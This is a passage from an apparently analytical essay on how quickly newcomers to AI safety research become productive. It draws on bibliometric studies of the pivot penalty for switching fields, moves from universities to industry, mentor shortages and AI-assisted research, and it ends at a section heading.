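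Milojević and colleagues found that researchers who published more at the start tended to have longer careers, but early output, citations and collaboration could not reliably predict whether a given person would stay. A real difference between groups of thousands can therefore be of little use in choosing between two applicants.

### What this means for short careers

Newcomers to AI safety may have short useful careers. They may leave, as many scientists do, or join a company and stop publishing. Their research may also lose its value if very advanced AI arrives within a few years, as Lawsen assumed when he calculated the downside of a doctorate.

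Under the random impact rule, the papers from a short career are, on average, as good as those a longer career would have added. Suppose Ines writes three papers and leaves, but would have written 30 if she had stayed. On average, her three papers would receive a tenth of the citations that all 30 would have. The loss is smaller if only her best paper matters. With the spread of luck that Sinatra and colleagues estimated, the best of 30 papers typically has about three times as many citations as the best of three. So a funder who hopes for a few outstanding results should worry less about early departures than one who wants a steady supply of papers.

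Departures also make a cohort's best work come earlier. If 100 people each published one paper a year until they left, and they left at the rate of the 2010 cohort, they would write about 650 papers in nine years, 43 per cent of them in the first three. If nobody left, the first three years would account for 33 per cent. The real share is below 43 per cent, because those who stay tend to publish more per year as their careers go on.

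Delay matters more when careers are short. At a steady rate of output, two years of preparation without publishing would reduce the number of papers by 8 per cent over a 25-year career and by 40 per cent over a five-year one. The random impact rule gives no reason to expect better later papers to make up for the loss. This weakly favours getting newcomers onto real projects early. The support is weak because the rule is based on people who had already learned enough to publish, so it can't show how good their papers would have been with less preparation.

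The random timing of scientists' most-cited papers also doesn't show who deserves the credit for them. An early paper may do as well as a later one because a mentor picked the question. Sinatra and colleagues found the same random timing when they divided the credit among co-authors in different ways, but citations can't establish whose idea a paper was. A newcomer who loses a good mentor after three papers may write a worse fourth one, even though the average scientist doesn't.

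## What newcomers from other fields lose by switching

The random impact rule treats a career as one sequence of papers, regardless of topic. Many people who train in alignment have already published in physics, mathematics or another branch of computer science, and others have spent years writing software. If topic made no difference, a physicist's first alignment paper would be as likely to succeed as another physics paper. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this across all of science in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*. They found that papers do worse the further they are from their author's earlier work, an effect they call the pivot penalty.

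### Measuring how far a researcher has moved

Hill and colleagues compare the journals that a paper cites with the journals that its author cited over the previous three years. They turn each set of references into a list of counts, with one number for each journal. If a is the list for the new paper and b is the list for the earlier work, then:

pivot size = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The fraction is 1 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 0 if the two lists have no journal in common. Pivot size therefore runs from 0 (no move) to 1 (a complete move).

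Suppose there are only two journals, one in physics and one in machine learning. A physicist's recent papers cited the physics journal 50 times and the machine learning journal never, so b is (50, 0). The physicist's new paper cites the physics journal 6 times and the machine learning journal 8 times, so a is (6, 8). Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding gives 300. Their lengths are 10 and 50, which multiply to 500. The fraction is 300/500, or 0.6, so the pivot size is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the new paper had cited only the machine learning journal, the pivot size would have been 1.

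The comparison goes back only three years, so a switch soon stops counting as a pivot. If the physicist publishes one paper a year, each with 20 references, and switches entirely to machine learning, the first four papers after the switch have pivot sizes of 1, 0.55, 0.11 and 0. The fourth paper scores the same as an insider's, whether or not the physicist has caught up with people who trained in the field.

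### How much worse distant papers do

The main result covers 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015. Hill and colleagues used the 5 per cent cut-off for hit papers and checked the result against several other measures.

| Measure | Smallest pivots | Largest pivots |
|---|---|---|
| Hit papers | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Citations compared with the average for the field and year | about 30% above | about 55% below |
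| Average citation percentile | 58th | 36th |
| Preprints that a journal or conference later published | nearly all | about two-thirds |

The last row uses 1.07 million preprints (papers that authors post before peer review) from 2015 to 2018. It suggests that the hit rates understate the problem, because a third of the most distant papers are never published. Hill and colleagues write that counting these papers would make the hit rate of the largest pivots about two-thirds lower, but by their formula it would be one-third lower, or about 1.5 per cent.

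Hill and colleagues found the penalty in 93.5 per cent of the 153 fields they tested. It also appears in American patents, so it affects engineers as well as academics. The other ten fields contain only 0.18 per cent of all papers, but the three largest are branches of computing, which matters for alignment. Hill and colleagues point out that databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a separate journal, so a computer scientist who cites the same conference every year can seem to keep changing direction. The larger branches of computing do show the usual penalty, though the same flaw probably makes their pivot sizes less accurate. The measure would be even less accurate for alignment, since much of the field's work is on forums.

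### Whether the move causes the loss

People who change direction often may be weaker researchers to begin with, which would make part of the gap a selection effect. To check, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, using 3.7 million records from 2005 to 2010. The chance of a hit fell by 7.5 percentage points between a pivot size of 0 and a pivot size of 1 across different people, but by only 4.1 points within one person's work. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from differences between the people who make large and small pivots.

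Another possibility is that the distant papers are just as good, but readers in the new field don't know the author. Hill and colleagues tested this by comparing papers that the same person had published in the same field, where the readers should be similar. The fall was 4.3 points, no smaller than before. When they compared papers by the same person in the same journal, the fall was 3.1 points, or 26 per cent smaller. Reputation could explain that reduction, but so could quality. If papers from large pivots are worse, they will tend to appear in lesser journals, and comparing papers within one journal misses part of that difference.

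Retractions can test whether switching topics lowers a researcher's hit rate, because they push researchers off a topic at a time they did not choose. Hill and colleagues followed people who had cited one of 13,455 retracted papers more than once but had not written it. They compared these people with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the first group's average pivot size rose by 0.037 more than the comparison group's, and its hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points more.

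Switching fields does seem to do harm, but retractions are a poor guide to how much. The retraction figures imply a fall of 19 percentage points for a complete pivot, more than four times the estimate from comparing papers by the same person. A retraction also makes some of a researcher's knowledge worthless, which would hurt them even if they stayed in their field. The problem is more obvious in a smaller test on psychologists who had relied on findings that later failed to replicate, where the same calculation gives an impossible fall of more than 100 percentage points.

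Hill and colleagues found a clear penalty even among researchers early in their careers, who have less to leave behind. They looked at papers from 2010 by authors who had published exactly five papers in the previous three years. The fall was 5.0 points for authors one to three years into their careers, 3.7 points for those at four to nine years, and 3.1 points for those at ten years or more. The differences between the groups could be chance, and a simpler analysis of all authors found a slightly larger penalty for older ones. Beginners with five recent papers are unusually productive, so the result may not apply to those with one or two.

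Most changes of field are less extreme than a complete pivot. When a scientist switches between broad fields, such as physics and computing, the average pivot size rises from about 0.5 to about 0.7. Hill and colleagues associate this with a fall of about 2 percentage points, or 40 per cent, in the chance of a hit. That estimate compares different people. If it shrinks as much as the overall gap did when Hill and colleagues compared people with themselves, the true fall is closer to 1 point, or about a fifth of the original chance.

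### COVID-19 as a parallel

Like alignment, COVID-19 research was a new field that many scientists entered because they thought the problem was urgent. Hill and colleagues found about 95,500 papers on it from 2020 alone. Some scientists moved much further from their earlier work than others, a distance measured as "pivot size". One who had been modelling crime had a pivot size of 0.95, one who had been studying immunity to HIV and influenza had 0.51, and one who already worked on a related coronavirus had 0.18.

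COVID-19 researchers made larger pivots than other scientists in 2020, and their papers attracted more attention on average. But among the COVID-19 papers, those by authors who had pivoted further did worse. COVID-19 papers had 28 per cent more authors than was usual in their fields, but larger teams, new collaborators and grant funding did not remove the penalty. It also remained when Hill and colleagues compared COVID-19 papers with other papers that the same people wrote that year.

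This evidence is weaker than the main result, because papers from 2020 had not had time to collect citations. Hill and colleagues instead scored each one by how often its journal had published hits over the previous twenty years, so they measured what editors thought of the papers. Larger pivots also went with worse results in fewer fields, 59.5 per cent for COVID-19 papers against 89.5 per cent for other papers that year. Some fields had only a few dozen COVID-19 papers, so many of the exceptions may be noise, but the penalty may also be milder when everyone is new to the topic.

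The extra attention an urgent topic attracts can outweigh the penalty for switching fields. Suppose a paper on an ordinary topic has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a hit, an urgent topic doubles that chance, and moving from a distant field cuts it by 40 per cent. The newcomer then has a 6 per cent chance, which is lower than the 10 per cent of someone already working nearby but higher than the 5 per cent the newcomer would have had in their old field.

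A result in *Become a better you* (2021) seems to contradict the pivot penalty. The paper compared scientists' later papers with their own earlier ones and found that those who had changed direction the most were the most likely to have gained in citations. One explanation discussed in the paper is that they moved to "hot" fields, where the average paper receives more citations. Hill and colleagues remove that advantage by comparing each paper only with others in its field. Selection could also contribute, since people whose early papers did badly have more reason to move and more room to improve. Either way, a scientist's papers can do worse than those of established researchers in the new field and still do better than the scientist's own earlier papers.

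Switching to COVID-19 research is an imperfect parallel to switching to alignment. Scientists moved within weeks and mostly without training, whereas alignment fellows get months of supervision. Newcomers to COVID-19 research also had to compete with virologists who had studied coronaviruses for years. Fewer people have that kind of head start in alignment, which might reduce the penalty for arriving late.

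### Students who change subject before a doctorate

Hill and colleagues include only people with at least five published works, who already have a research record in a field they could leave. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier career stage in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, using 171,347 applications for doctoral places at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5 per cent of applications, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree.

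Xiang and colleagues measured the distance between the two subjects from the words researchers use in their abstracts. Most moves were modest, with an average distance of 0.305. That is close to the distance between physics and astronomy (0.32) and about half that between psychology and neuroscience (0.64). After adjusting for grades and other recorded traits, an average move lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15 per cent.

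Students who had changed subject also graduated more slowly. For the average move, their hazard was 10.7 per cent lower, meaning that those who had not yet graduated did so at a lower rate at any given moment. By the time half of the students who kept their subject have graduated, 46 per cent of the switchers have.

The estimated delay from switching fields is small. Suppose nobody can graduate before the end of year four, and students who kept their subject then take another two years on average. Switchers, with a graduation hazard 10.7 per cent lower, would take about 2.24 years, nearly three months longer. But the estimate comes from only 4,862 enrolled students, and the true reduction in hazard could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 19 per cent. The model also can't fully separate students who finish late from those who never finish. If the effect grows with the distance between fields,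 as the model assumes, a move as large as psychology to neuroscience would reduce the hazard by 21 per cent.

The switchers published about as much as other students and received about as many citations. The model's best estimates for the average move are 8 per cent more papers and 4 per cent fewer citations, and neither differs reliably from zero. Switchers were also no more likely to be in the top fifth of their cohort for citations, so there is no sign that changing subject greatly benefits a few students. The publication data are rough because Xiang and colleagues matched students to papers by name and counted the 28 per cent with no match as having published nothing.

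The penalty for switching could be larger than it appears, because admissions committees accepted switchers less often and those who got in may have had strengths that the data do not record. Xiang and colleagues make this point and do not claim that changing subject caused the slower graduation. The data also come from a single university.

The different results for students and established scientists may both be right. Students have little expertise to lose, and most work on problems that a supervisor who knows the field helped to choose. They lack coursework, which takes time to make up but need not make their papers worse. An established scientist who moves has nobody to fill the gaps and may start publishing before filling them. If this explanation is correct, newcomers who switch early and under supervision mostly lose time, while those who switch later and alone write worse papers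 at first.

### The burden of knowledge

The missing knowledge may also grow as a field gets older. Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* that each generation of innovators has to learn more than the last before it can add anything new. People can train for longer or specialise more narrowly, though specialists know less outside their own area and so need to work in teams. Either response reduces what each person can do alone, which Jones thinks slows economic growth. In a 2005 working-paper version, he derived six predictions from this theory and found evidence consistent with all of them in data on individual inventors. He argued that it could also explain why doctorates had become longer.

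Longer training shortens the productive part of a career unless that part also ends later. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008) found that Nobel laureates and great inventors became much less productive at young ages over the twentieth century, with no compensating gain after middle age. If a scientist's most productive years run from the end of training to 60, finishing at 30 instead of 25 removes 5 of those 35 years, or 14 per cent.

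Alignment might escape much of this burden because it is young. It has fewer settled results to learn, and some newcomers have started useful work after only weeks of preparation. Quantum mechanics is a historical precedent. *Age dynamics in scientific creativity* (Jones and Weinberg, 2011) found that the age at which Nobel laureates did their prize-winning work depended on how long people in the field trained and on how much of its best work was theoretical. Scientific American's *Age for Nobel-Winning Work Rises* reports that by 2000 most laureates had done that work after the age of 40, whereas about two-thirds of the few winners before 1905 had done it before 40. This trend reversed in physics while quantum mechanics was new and older physicists knew a great deal that was no longer useful. According to Kellogg School of Management (2011), the chance that a great contribution in physics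 was theoretical peaked in 1933, when young physicists were unusually successful.

Quantum mechanics, however, is better evidence for the benefits of youth than for the benefits of switching fields. Its young pioneers had mostly trained in physics, and in the early twentieth century most laureates had a doctorate by 25. Their training was short and in the right subject, while a biologist who moves into alignment at 35 has trained for longer in a different one. Much alignment work is also experimental, and Scientific American reports that Jones and Weinberg expect experimental work to favour people who have had time to accumulate knowledge. Larivière's data on doctoral students in Quebec suggest the opposite, since students' papers did relatively well in empirical fields, but those students were helping with projects, whereas the laureates were leading theirs.

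Working in a young field can also require a lot of knowledge from older ones. Someone who wants to find out how a language model represents deception needs to know how such models work, how people train them and how to design a fair experiment. Only a little of this knowledge comes from alignment research. The rest comes from machine learning and statistics, which are growing quickly. A newcomer who already knows machine learning has little left to learn, while a biologist may need years. The gap between what newcomers know and what the project requires is therefore a better guide to how much they must learn than the field's age.

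There are also reasons to doubt the theory itself. *Against the burden of knowledge*, a post on LessWrong, notes that other causes could slow progress as research spending rises. Inventions may face more obstacles to becoming products, or scientific institutions may waste the extra money. Accumulated knowledge can also help newcomers, because a good software library or textbook lets them use a method without repeating the work that produced it. The amount a person has to learn can therefore grow more slowly than the field.

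Too much attachment to old knowledge may even be a handicap. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) scored how quickly each of 3 million scientists entered new fields, assuming that the number of fields F grows with the number of papers N as F ~ N^β. With a constant of 1, a scientist with the social scientist Herbert Simon's β of 0.72 would reach about 27 fields after 100 papers, while a specialist physicist in their data with a β of 0.23 would reach about three.

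Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the quarter who moved between fields the most published fewer papers per year. But they were more likely at every stage to write highly disruptive papers, which later researchers cite instead of the work that came before. Late in their careers, they wrote such papers about as often as specialists did at the start of theirs. Lin and colleagues think movers write disruptive papers more often because they are less attached to what they read during training.

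The study shows that the pivot penalty in citations can exist alongside a long-run advantage of another kind, but it is not evidence that newcomers should expect a reward for switching. Its sample excludes anyone who left research within 40 years, including people for whom switching went badly. Disruptiveness depends on the pattern of citations, not their number, so a disruptive paper can have few readers. People who keep changing fields may also simply be more original.

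### Which newcomers the evidence describes

The pivot penalty matters most for newcomers who have already published several papers in another field. For a physicist with ten papers, a reasonable guess is that the first one or two alignment papers are 20 to 40 per cent less likely to be hits than those of a similar researcher already working in the area. This gives some support to MATS's practice of marking down applicants with more distant experience, although a research score is not the same as the chance of a hit. The penalty should shrink as the newcomer learns, but nobody has measured how quickly this happens in alignment.

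For recent graduates, the study of doctoral applicants is a better guide, and it suggests a delay of months. But it can't show what happens to someone who switches through a three-month fellowship, which leaves no time for the extra courses a doctoral student can take.

Neither study provides much evidence about Ines, the software engineer. She has no papers, so she has no pivot size, and she did not apply for a doctorate. Her programming skills may carry over almost completely, since a training script works much the same way whatever the research question. She lacks research experience, but she would have lacked it in her old field too. Despite their problems, publication counts from fellowships are better evidence about people like her.

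The pivot data also leave out the months people spend learning before their first paper in a new field, and everyone who tried to move and never published. Because of both omissions, the data understate what people lose by switching. A newcomer's time to first output has to be estimated from other evidence, and the pivot penalty then applied to what they produce.

Finally, comparing each paper only with others in its field leaves out any difference in importance between fields. Suppose a physicist's chance of a hit falls from 5 per cent to 4 per cent on moving into alignment. Their average paper is still more valuable after the move if a hit in alignment is worth more than 1.25 times a hit in physics. If the chance falls to 3 per cent, a hit in alignment must be worth more than about 1.7 times a hit in physics. People who enter alignment because they fear a catastrophe usually think the ratio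 is far higher, and citation data can't show whether they are right.

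## How universities, companies and mentors affect early output

Two newcomers with the same background may produce very different amounts of work if one joins a well-funded group and the other works alone. It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the group, because the best groups can also choose the best people. Most of the evidence is about professors, so it may not fully apply to newcomers.

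### Where professors work

Way and colleagues ranked the computer science departments they studied by how well they placed their graduates in other prestigious departments. Each ten places higher in the ranking was associated with about 2.7 more papers over a professor's first ten years. Professors in the top fifth of departments also became last authors sooner, probably because they recruited students earlier and had larger groups.

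Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, matched the same group of professors in two ways to separate the effect of where they worked from the effect of where they trained. One comparison paired professors who had similarly prestigious jobs but had trained at different places. The other paired professors who worked at different places but had similarly prestigious training and similar publication records before they were hired.

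| What the pair had in common | How the pair differed | Extra papers in first five years | Extra citations in first five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige of workplace | One had more prestigious training | No reliable difference | 301 |
| Prestige of training, earlier record | One had a more prestigious job | 5.1 | 344 |

The workplace seems to affect how much professors publish, while workplace and training both affect how often others cite them. But the professor with the better job published more in only 57 per cent of pairs, so a minority of pairs with large gaps must account for much of the average difference.

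Way, Morgan and colleagues found support for the idea that good departments raise output by making research easier. They found little support for the ideas that these departments hire more productive people, push everyone to meet a higher standard, or keep only the most productive. New professors' output before they were hired differed by only 0.28 papers for every ten places in the department ranking. Most did not move towards their new department's typical output, and about 72 per cent were still in the same department in 2017, whatever its prestige.

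This argument by elimination works only if the pairs were truly alike. Hiring committees read reference letters and meet candidates, so they may notice promise that a publication list doesn't show. Way and colleagues reply that such promise should already have produced more papers, but this is not entirely convincing, because a student's early papers also depend on the supervisor.

Departments most likely make research easier by supplying people to do it. Professors published more in departments with more doctoral students per professor, although the additional papers weren't necessarily cited more. Zhang and co-authors (2022) reached a similar conclusion across 25 disciplines, according to a summary in *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023). Using data on 78,000 professors, they compared mid-career researchers who moved to places with more available labour with similar researchers who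 moved to places with less. Funded labour and research grants explained much of the high output of elite universities.

This finding is less encouraging for newcomers than it sounds, because they supply the labour. If every student writes one paper a year with their supervisor, a professor with six students publishes twice as many papers as a professor with three, but each student still publishes one. Students in the larger group may even be worse off if they each get half as much of the professor's time.

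Some research puts more weight on the person than on the institution. *The European research elite* (2025) found that institutional factors did little to predict which academics in 11 countries were highly productive, and suggested that some people have a stronger inner drive to do research. *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes* (2024), a study of 320,000 late-career scientists, found that most stayed in the productivity class they entered early in their careers. But it could not observe their resources or working conditions, so their consistency could reflect personal traits or, for example, a whole career in one well-funded laboratory.

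*Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) found that professors at American universities who had trained abroad published 1.13 more papers a year than other professors, including 0.09 more in the top 1 per cent by citations. Compared only with people in the same university, field, rank and year, they still published 0.89 more papers but had no lead in top papers. This suggests that the number of papers depends mainly on the professor and their success mainly on the university, which is nearly the reverse of the result for computer scientists. But if universities hire people for their ability to write excellent papers, colleagues will have similar ability, and its effect will look like an effect of the university.

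The workplace probably affects professors' output, but none of these studies measures how much a newcomer would gain from a better workplace.

### Who moves to companies

Many newcomers, and many of the researchers who could supervise them, now work at companies. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publications to American employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. The median age of those in industry fell from 39 to 37, while in universities it stayed at 42. Among academics under 40, the share leaving for industry each year rose from about 4.4 per cent in 2010 to 6.6 per cent in 2021.

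Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in 2023 that 70 per cent of new doctoral graduates went straight into industry, according to *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025). The shift to industry is smaller in computer science as a whole. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed about 150,000 people worldwide who had published at computer science conferences. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of those with doctorates who were in academia three years after earning them fell from 61 to 47 per cent. The share at six large technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) rose from 5 to 11 per cent.

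A newcomer's first good paper can help cause the move. Miserocchi and colleagues studied about 18,000 authors who first submitted between 2017 and 2020 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes its reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. They compared accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar reviews, backgrounds and job histories. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Among students, acceptance moved men towards the companies and women towards tenure-track university jobs.

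The method assumes that reviews and job histories capture everything important about the authors, but those who already wanted a company job may have chosen topics that both reviewers and recruiters liked. Still, the result fits *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), which found that young, highly cited academics from leading institutions were the most likely to leave academia.

Akcigit and colleagues found that AI researchers who moved from universities to industry earned 63 per cent more than similar researchers who moved between universities. About 70 per cent of those who moved to industry were still there five years later. The average academic AI salary fell by 22 per cent after inflation between 2001 and 2021, partly because the data included a growing number of doctoral students and part-time teachers.

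### What happens to their papers

People who move to a company publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues compared them with people of the same age and field who changed universities at the same time, which removes any general effect of changing jobs. Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who joined the six companies with people who started tenure-track jobs.

| Study | Time since the move | Change in papers relative to the comparison group |
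|---|---|---|
| Akcigit and colleagues, AI researchers | 3 years | 65% fewer |
| Miserocchi and colleagues, AI papers | 5 years | 46% fewer |
| Miserocchi and colleagues, other computer science papers | 5 years | 65% fewer |

Most of the movers kept publishing. In the study by Akcigit and colleagues, the chance of publishing anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points, a third of its earlier level. About 60 per cent of movers must therefore have published something each year, and they wrote roughly half as many papers as they would have otherwise. Their patents rose by 530 per cent, but from a low base, since the chance of getting a patent in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points.

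The comparison with tenure-track professors probably overstates how much output a person loses by joining a company. A new professor's paper count rises as students arrive, so part of the gap comes from the professor's growing group. Miserocchi and colleagues add that people may publish unusually many papers just before a move to attract an offer, which would also exaggerate the loss. They note that the comparison could instead understate the loss, because those who joined the companies were already increasing their output faster than those who became professors and might have kept doing so.

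The studies disagree about whether the papers researchers still publish after joining companies are better. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the six companies produced more AI papers in the top tenth by citations, but fewer such papers in the rest of computer science. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that both impact and novelty fell after researchers moved to industry. According to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), that study covered 143,000 researchers and 1.7 million papers, and the decline was greater for those who had spent longer in industry. Miserocchi and colleagues say an earlier version of the study, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), found a temporary rise in citations.

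Both findings could be true. The six companies are among the richest employers in the field, so their staff may do better than people who move to an ordinary firm. A rise in the first five years could also disappear later. Citations depend on more than the quality of the research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found a citation advantage for papers funded by large technology companies, and a famous company's name on a paper probably attracts readers. A newcomer who joins such a company could gain citations without becoming a better researcher.

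### Research that companies do not publish

In 2019, industry employed 68 per cent of the AI researchers in the American data but produced about 32 per cent of the papers. On those figures, the average university researcher published about 4.5 times as many papers as the average industry researcher.

That ratio exaggerates the real difference in research output. Akcigit and colleagues count anyone whose papers are mostly in AI as an AI researcher from their first paper onwards. An engineer who wrote one AI paper as a student and has built products ever since therefore still counts, although nobody would expect them to publish. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reports that industrial laboratories have also been publishing less under commercial pressure. One entrepreneur told the site that publishing papers makes sense only once a start-up is profitable.

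The largest AI developers can publish few papers and still influence the field. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted generative AI papers from 2020 to March 2025, adjusting for the number of authors from each organisation. OpenAI had 64 and Anthropic had 62, but both were widely cited. Companies also received more citations than universities for research on safety and reliability. A newcomer at such a company might co-author very few papers, each with many readers.

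Suppose two equally able newcomers each finish six projects in three years. The first, at a university, publishes all six, while the second, at a company, publishes two and uses the remaining four to change how the company tests its models. The first looks three times as productive by paper count, although the second may have done more to prevent harm. But the four unpublished projects might have achieved nothing, and outsiders couldn't tell whether they had. Researchers elsewhere can't build on them, so even a very useful result may help only one company.

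A fellowship that tracks only its alumni's papers would miss this work. It could also ask a former fellow's manager, in confidence, which projects changed a decision and what the fellow contributed to them. Managers have reasons to overstate their teams' work, but their answers would be better than counting four finished projects as no output.

### What computing budgets change

A newcomer's computing budget affects which experiments they can attempt. Comparing a new training method with a baseline on three models, with each test repeated five times, takes 30 runs. At 100 dollars a run, the comparison costs 3,000 dollars, which many university groups could afford. At 2,000 dollars a run, it costs 60,000 dollars, roughly what an Anthropic fellow gets for computing over four months. A student with a tenth of that budget could afford only three runs, and would have to switch to smaller models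 or cut back on runs, including the repeats.

Akcigit and colleagues argue that the fixed costs of modern AI research have shifted the advantage from universities to companies. Their history of the field suggests that this was less true at the start. Google set up a research team in 2011 that trained neural networks on about 16,000 processors. The next year, Geoffrey Hinton and two of his graduate students at the University of Toronto won the main image-recognition contest by a large margin with a network called AlexNet. A university team with a better method could still beat better-funded competitors. Google soon hired all three researchers.

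Access to the most advanced models matters more in safety research than in many other fields, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable systems. A new researcher at a university who needs a collaborator to check a result on a large model could easily wait longer than the original experiment took, though a good mentor at a company can shorten the wait.

### How mentors' time limits training

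There is fairly strong evidence, including Waldinger's study of German mathematicians, that young researchers benefit from having good people around them. Such people are scarce, but there may be more suitable mentors than a list of famous names suggests. An older study of mathematicians, cited by Way and colleagues, found that students trained early in a professor's career went on to supervise more students than those the same professor trained late. Supervising many students doesn't necessarily mean doing good research, and a mathematics doctorate is much longer than a fellowship, but the result gives some reason to let researchers mentor before they are well known.

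Companies may make supervision scarcer by hiring academics. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta used to let established academics keep part-time university posts so they could continue training students. Some professors think this has become less common because companies are competing so hard for talent, while others see no change. Akcigit and colleagues found that more AI academics held second jobs after 2017, but their data end in 2021. Miserocchi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that when technology companies hired AI professors away, fewer of the students left behind founded start-ups. This evidence doesn't cover the students' research, but it suggests that universities lose more than a professor's own papers when the professor leaves.

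In AI safety, a shortage of mentors already limits how many people can train, and money for stipends would not solve it. MATS turned away roughly 480 finalists in 2026. Accepting them all would have required about 160 more mentors, if each mentor took three fellows.

Mentors come mostly from earlier trainees, so the shortage can ease only as fast as trainees become mentors. Let M be the number of mentors in a given year and d the share who stop mentoring each year. Each mentor takes n trainees a year, and a share s of them become mentors L years after they start. Then:

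M(next year) = (1 − d) × M(this year) + s × n × M(L years before next year)

Suppose each mentor takes two trainees a year and a tenth of mentors stop mentoring each year. These numbers are invented, but working through them shows which changes matter most.

| Share of trainees who become mentors | Years until they do | Long-run growth in mentors | Time for the number to double |
|---|---|---|---|
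| 10% | 5 | 6% a year | 12 years |
| 10% | 2 | 8% a year | 9 years |
| 20% | 5 | 14% a year | 5 years |
| 5% | 5 | none | never |

Doubling the share of trainees who become mentors helps more than cutting the time it takes them from five years to two. If half of the would-be mentors take jobs that leave them no time to mentor, the share falls from 10 to 5 per cent and growth stops. Trainees who join companies can still become mentors if their employer allows time for it. Anthropic's own staff, for example, supervise its fellows.

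A larger intake may not speed up growth. In the model, doubling the number of trainees per mentor has the same effect on growth as doubling the share of trainees who become mentors, but only if the trainees are as well prepared as before. If each trainee gets half as much attention and is half as likely to become a mentor, the programme will train twice as many fellows but produce no more mentors.

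## Whether AI tools shorten the way to productive research

Newcomers who get little of a mentor's time can now ask an AI assistant for help with code, reading and writing. This might shorten their time to productivity, but almost everyone in the career studies trained before such assistants existed. The best long-run evidence is about older kinds of AI, and most of the evidence on assistants comes from experiments lasting an hour or a few days.

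### Natural scientists who used AI led papers earlier

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; later accepted by Nature) compared natural scientists who had used AI in their research with those who had not. It covered 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model flagged 310,957 of them, or 0.75 per cent, as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts.

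Hao and colleagues call a scientist "established" from the first paper they lead as last author. They checked this definition against scientists' own statements of their contributions. Before that paper, people mostly ran experiments and analysed data. Their share of conceptual work, such as coming up with ideas, rose until they led a paper and then levelled off. The definition is a reasonable sign of research independence, though it dates independence too late for people who already choose their own questions while a senior colleague is still the last author.

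Scientists who used AI took an expected 7.33 years to become established, and others took 8.70. To get these figures, Hao and colleagues assumed that a junior scientist has the same chance of leading a first paper in every year. If λ is the yearly rate, the share still junior after t years is:

S(t) = e^(−λt)

The average wait is then 1/λ + 1, with the extra year added because they count only waits of more than a year. The two averages imply that λ is about 0.158 for AI users and 0.130 for others, so 14.6 per cent of the AI users who are still junior become established each year, compared with 12.2 per cent of the others. Half of the AI users become established within 5.4 years and half of the others within 6.3, so the typical gap is about 11 months, rather than the 16 months between the averages.

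A scientist is surely more likely to lead a first paper in year eight than in year two, but the curves fit the data closely. The averages also cover only people who became established, because Hao and colleagues fitted a separate model to those who left. Among junior scientists who used AI, 45 per cent became established, which they report as about 14 per cent higher than for others. The evidence for that difference is weak. In four of the six fields, chance alone could have produced a difference that large nearly one time in five, and in the other two the evidence was even weaker.

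### Why the AI users may have been quicker anyway

People who take up a new method early may be more ambitious, or work in richer laboratories. To account for this, Hao and colleagues matched 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who never used it but had done about as well in their first three years. By year ten, the AI users were receiving 24 per cent more citations a year and publishing 10 per cent more papers. Without matching, AI users published about three times as many papers a year as others, so most of the raw advantage seems to come from differences between the scientists who use AI and those who don't. Hao and colleagues did not match scientists in this way when they estimated how long it takes to become established. If the 1.37-year gap in that estimate shrank by a roughly similar proportion, little of it would be left.

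Follow-up time may also distort the result. Hao and colleagues excluded people who were still publishing after 2022 because their career outcomes were not yet known. AI use was rare until recently, so most AI users started late, and late starters could enter the data only if their outcomes came quickly. Suppose everyone takes between 2 and 14 years to lead a paper, with or without AI, and every wait in that range is equally likely. People who started in 1990 had time for any of these waits, which average 8 years. People who started in 2012 could appear only with waits of up to 10 years, which average 6. A group made up mostly of recent starters would therefore look almost two years faster even if AI had no effect. The model does not appear to adjust for starting year.

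Members of smaller teams also have better odds of being the last author, because each paper has only one. Papers that used AI had 5.6 authors on average and other papers had 6.9. Most of the difference was in junior scientists, with an average of 2.0 on teams that used AI and 2.9 on other teams. This may mean that projects using AI needed fewer of them.

Finally, most of these scientists used different kinds of AI from those a newcomer would use today. The most common methods were statistical and image-recognition techniques, so a typical user might have trained a model to classify medical scans. Hao and colleagues could not repeat the career analysis for the period since 2023, when assistants such as ChatGPT became common, because nobody has had time to build a career since then. They also excluded computer science and mathematics, the fields closest to alignment. The gap of 1.37 years is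 therefore a poor estimate of how much an assistant helps a new alignment researcher.

### Whether AI knowledge pays juniors more than seniors

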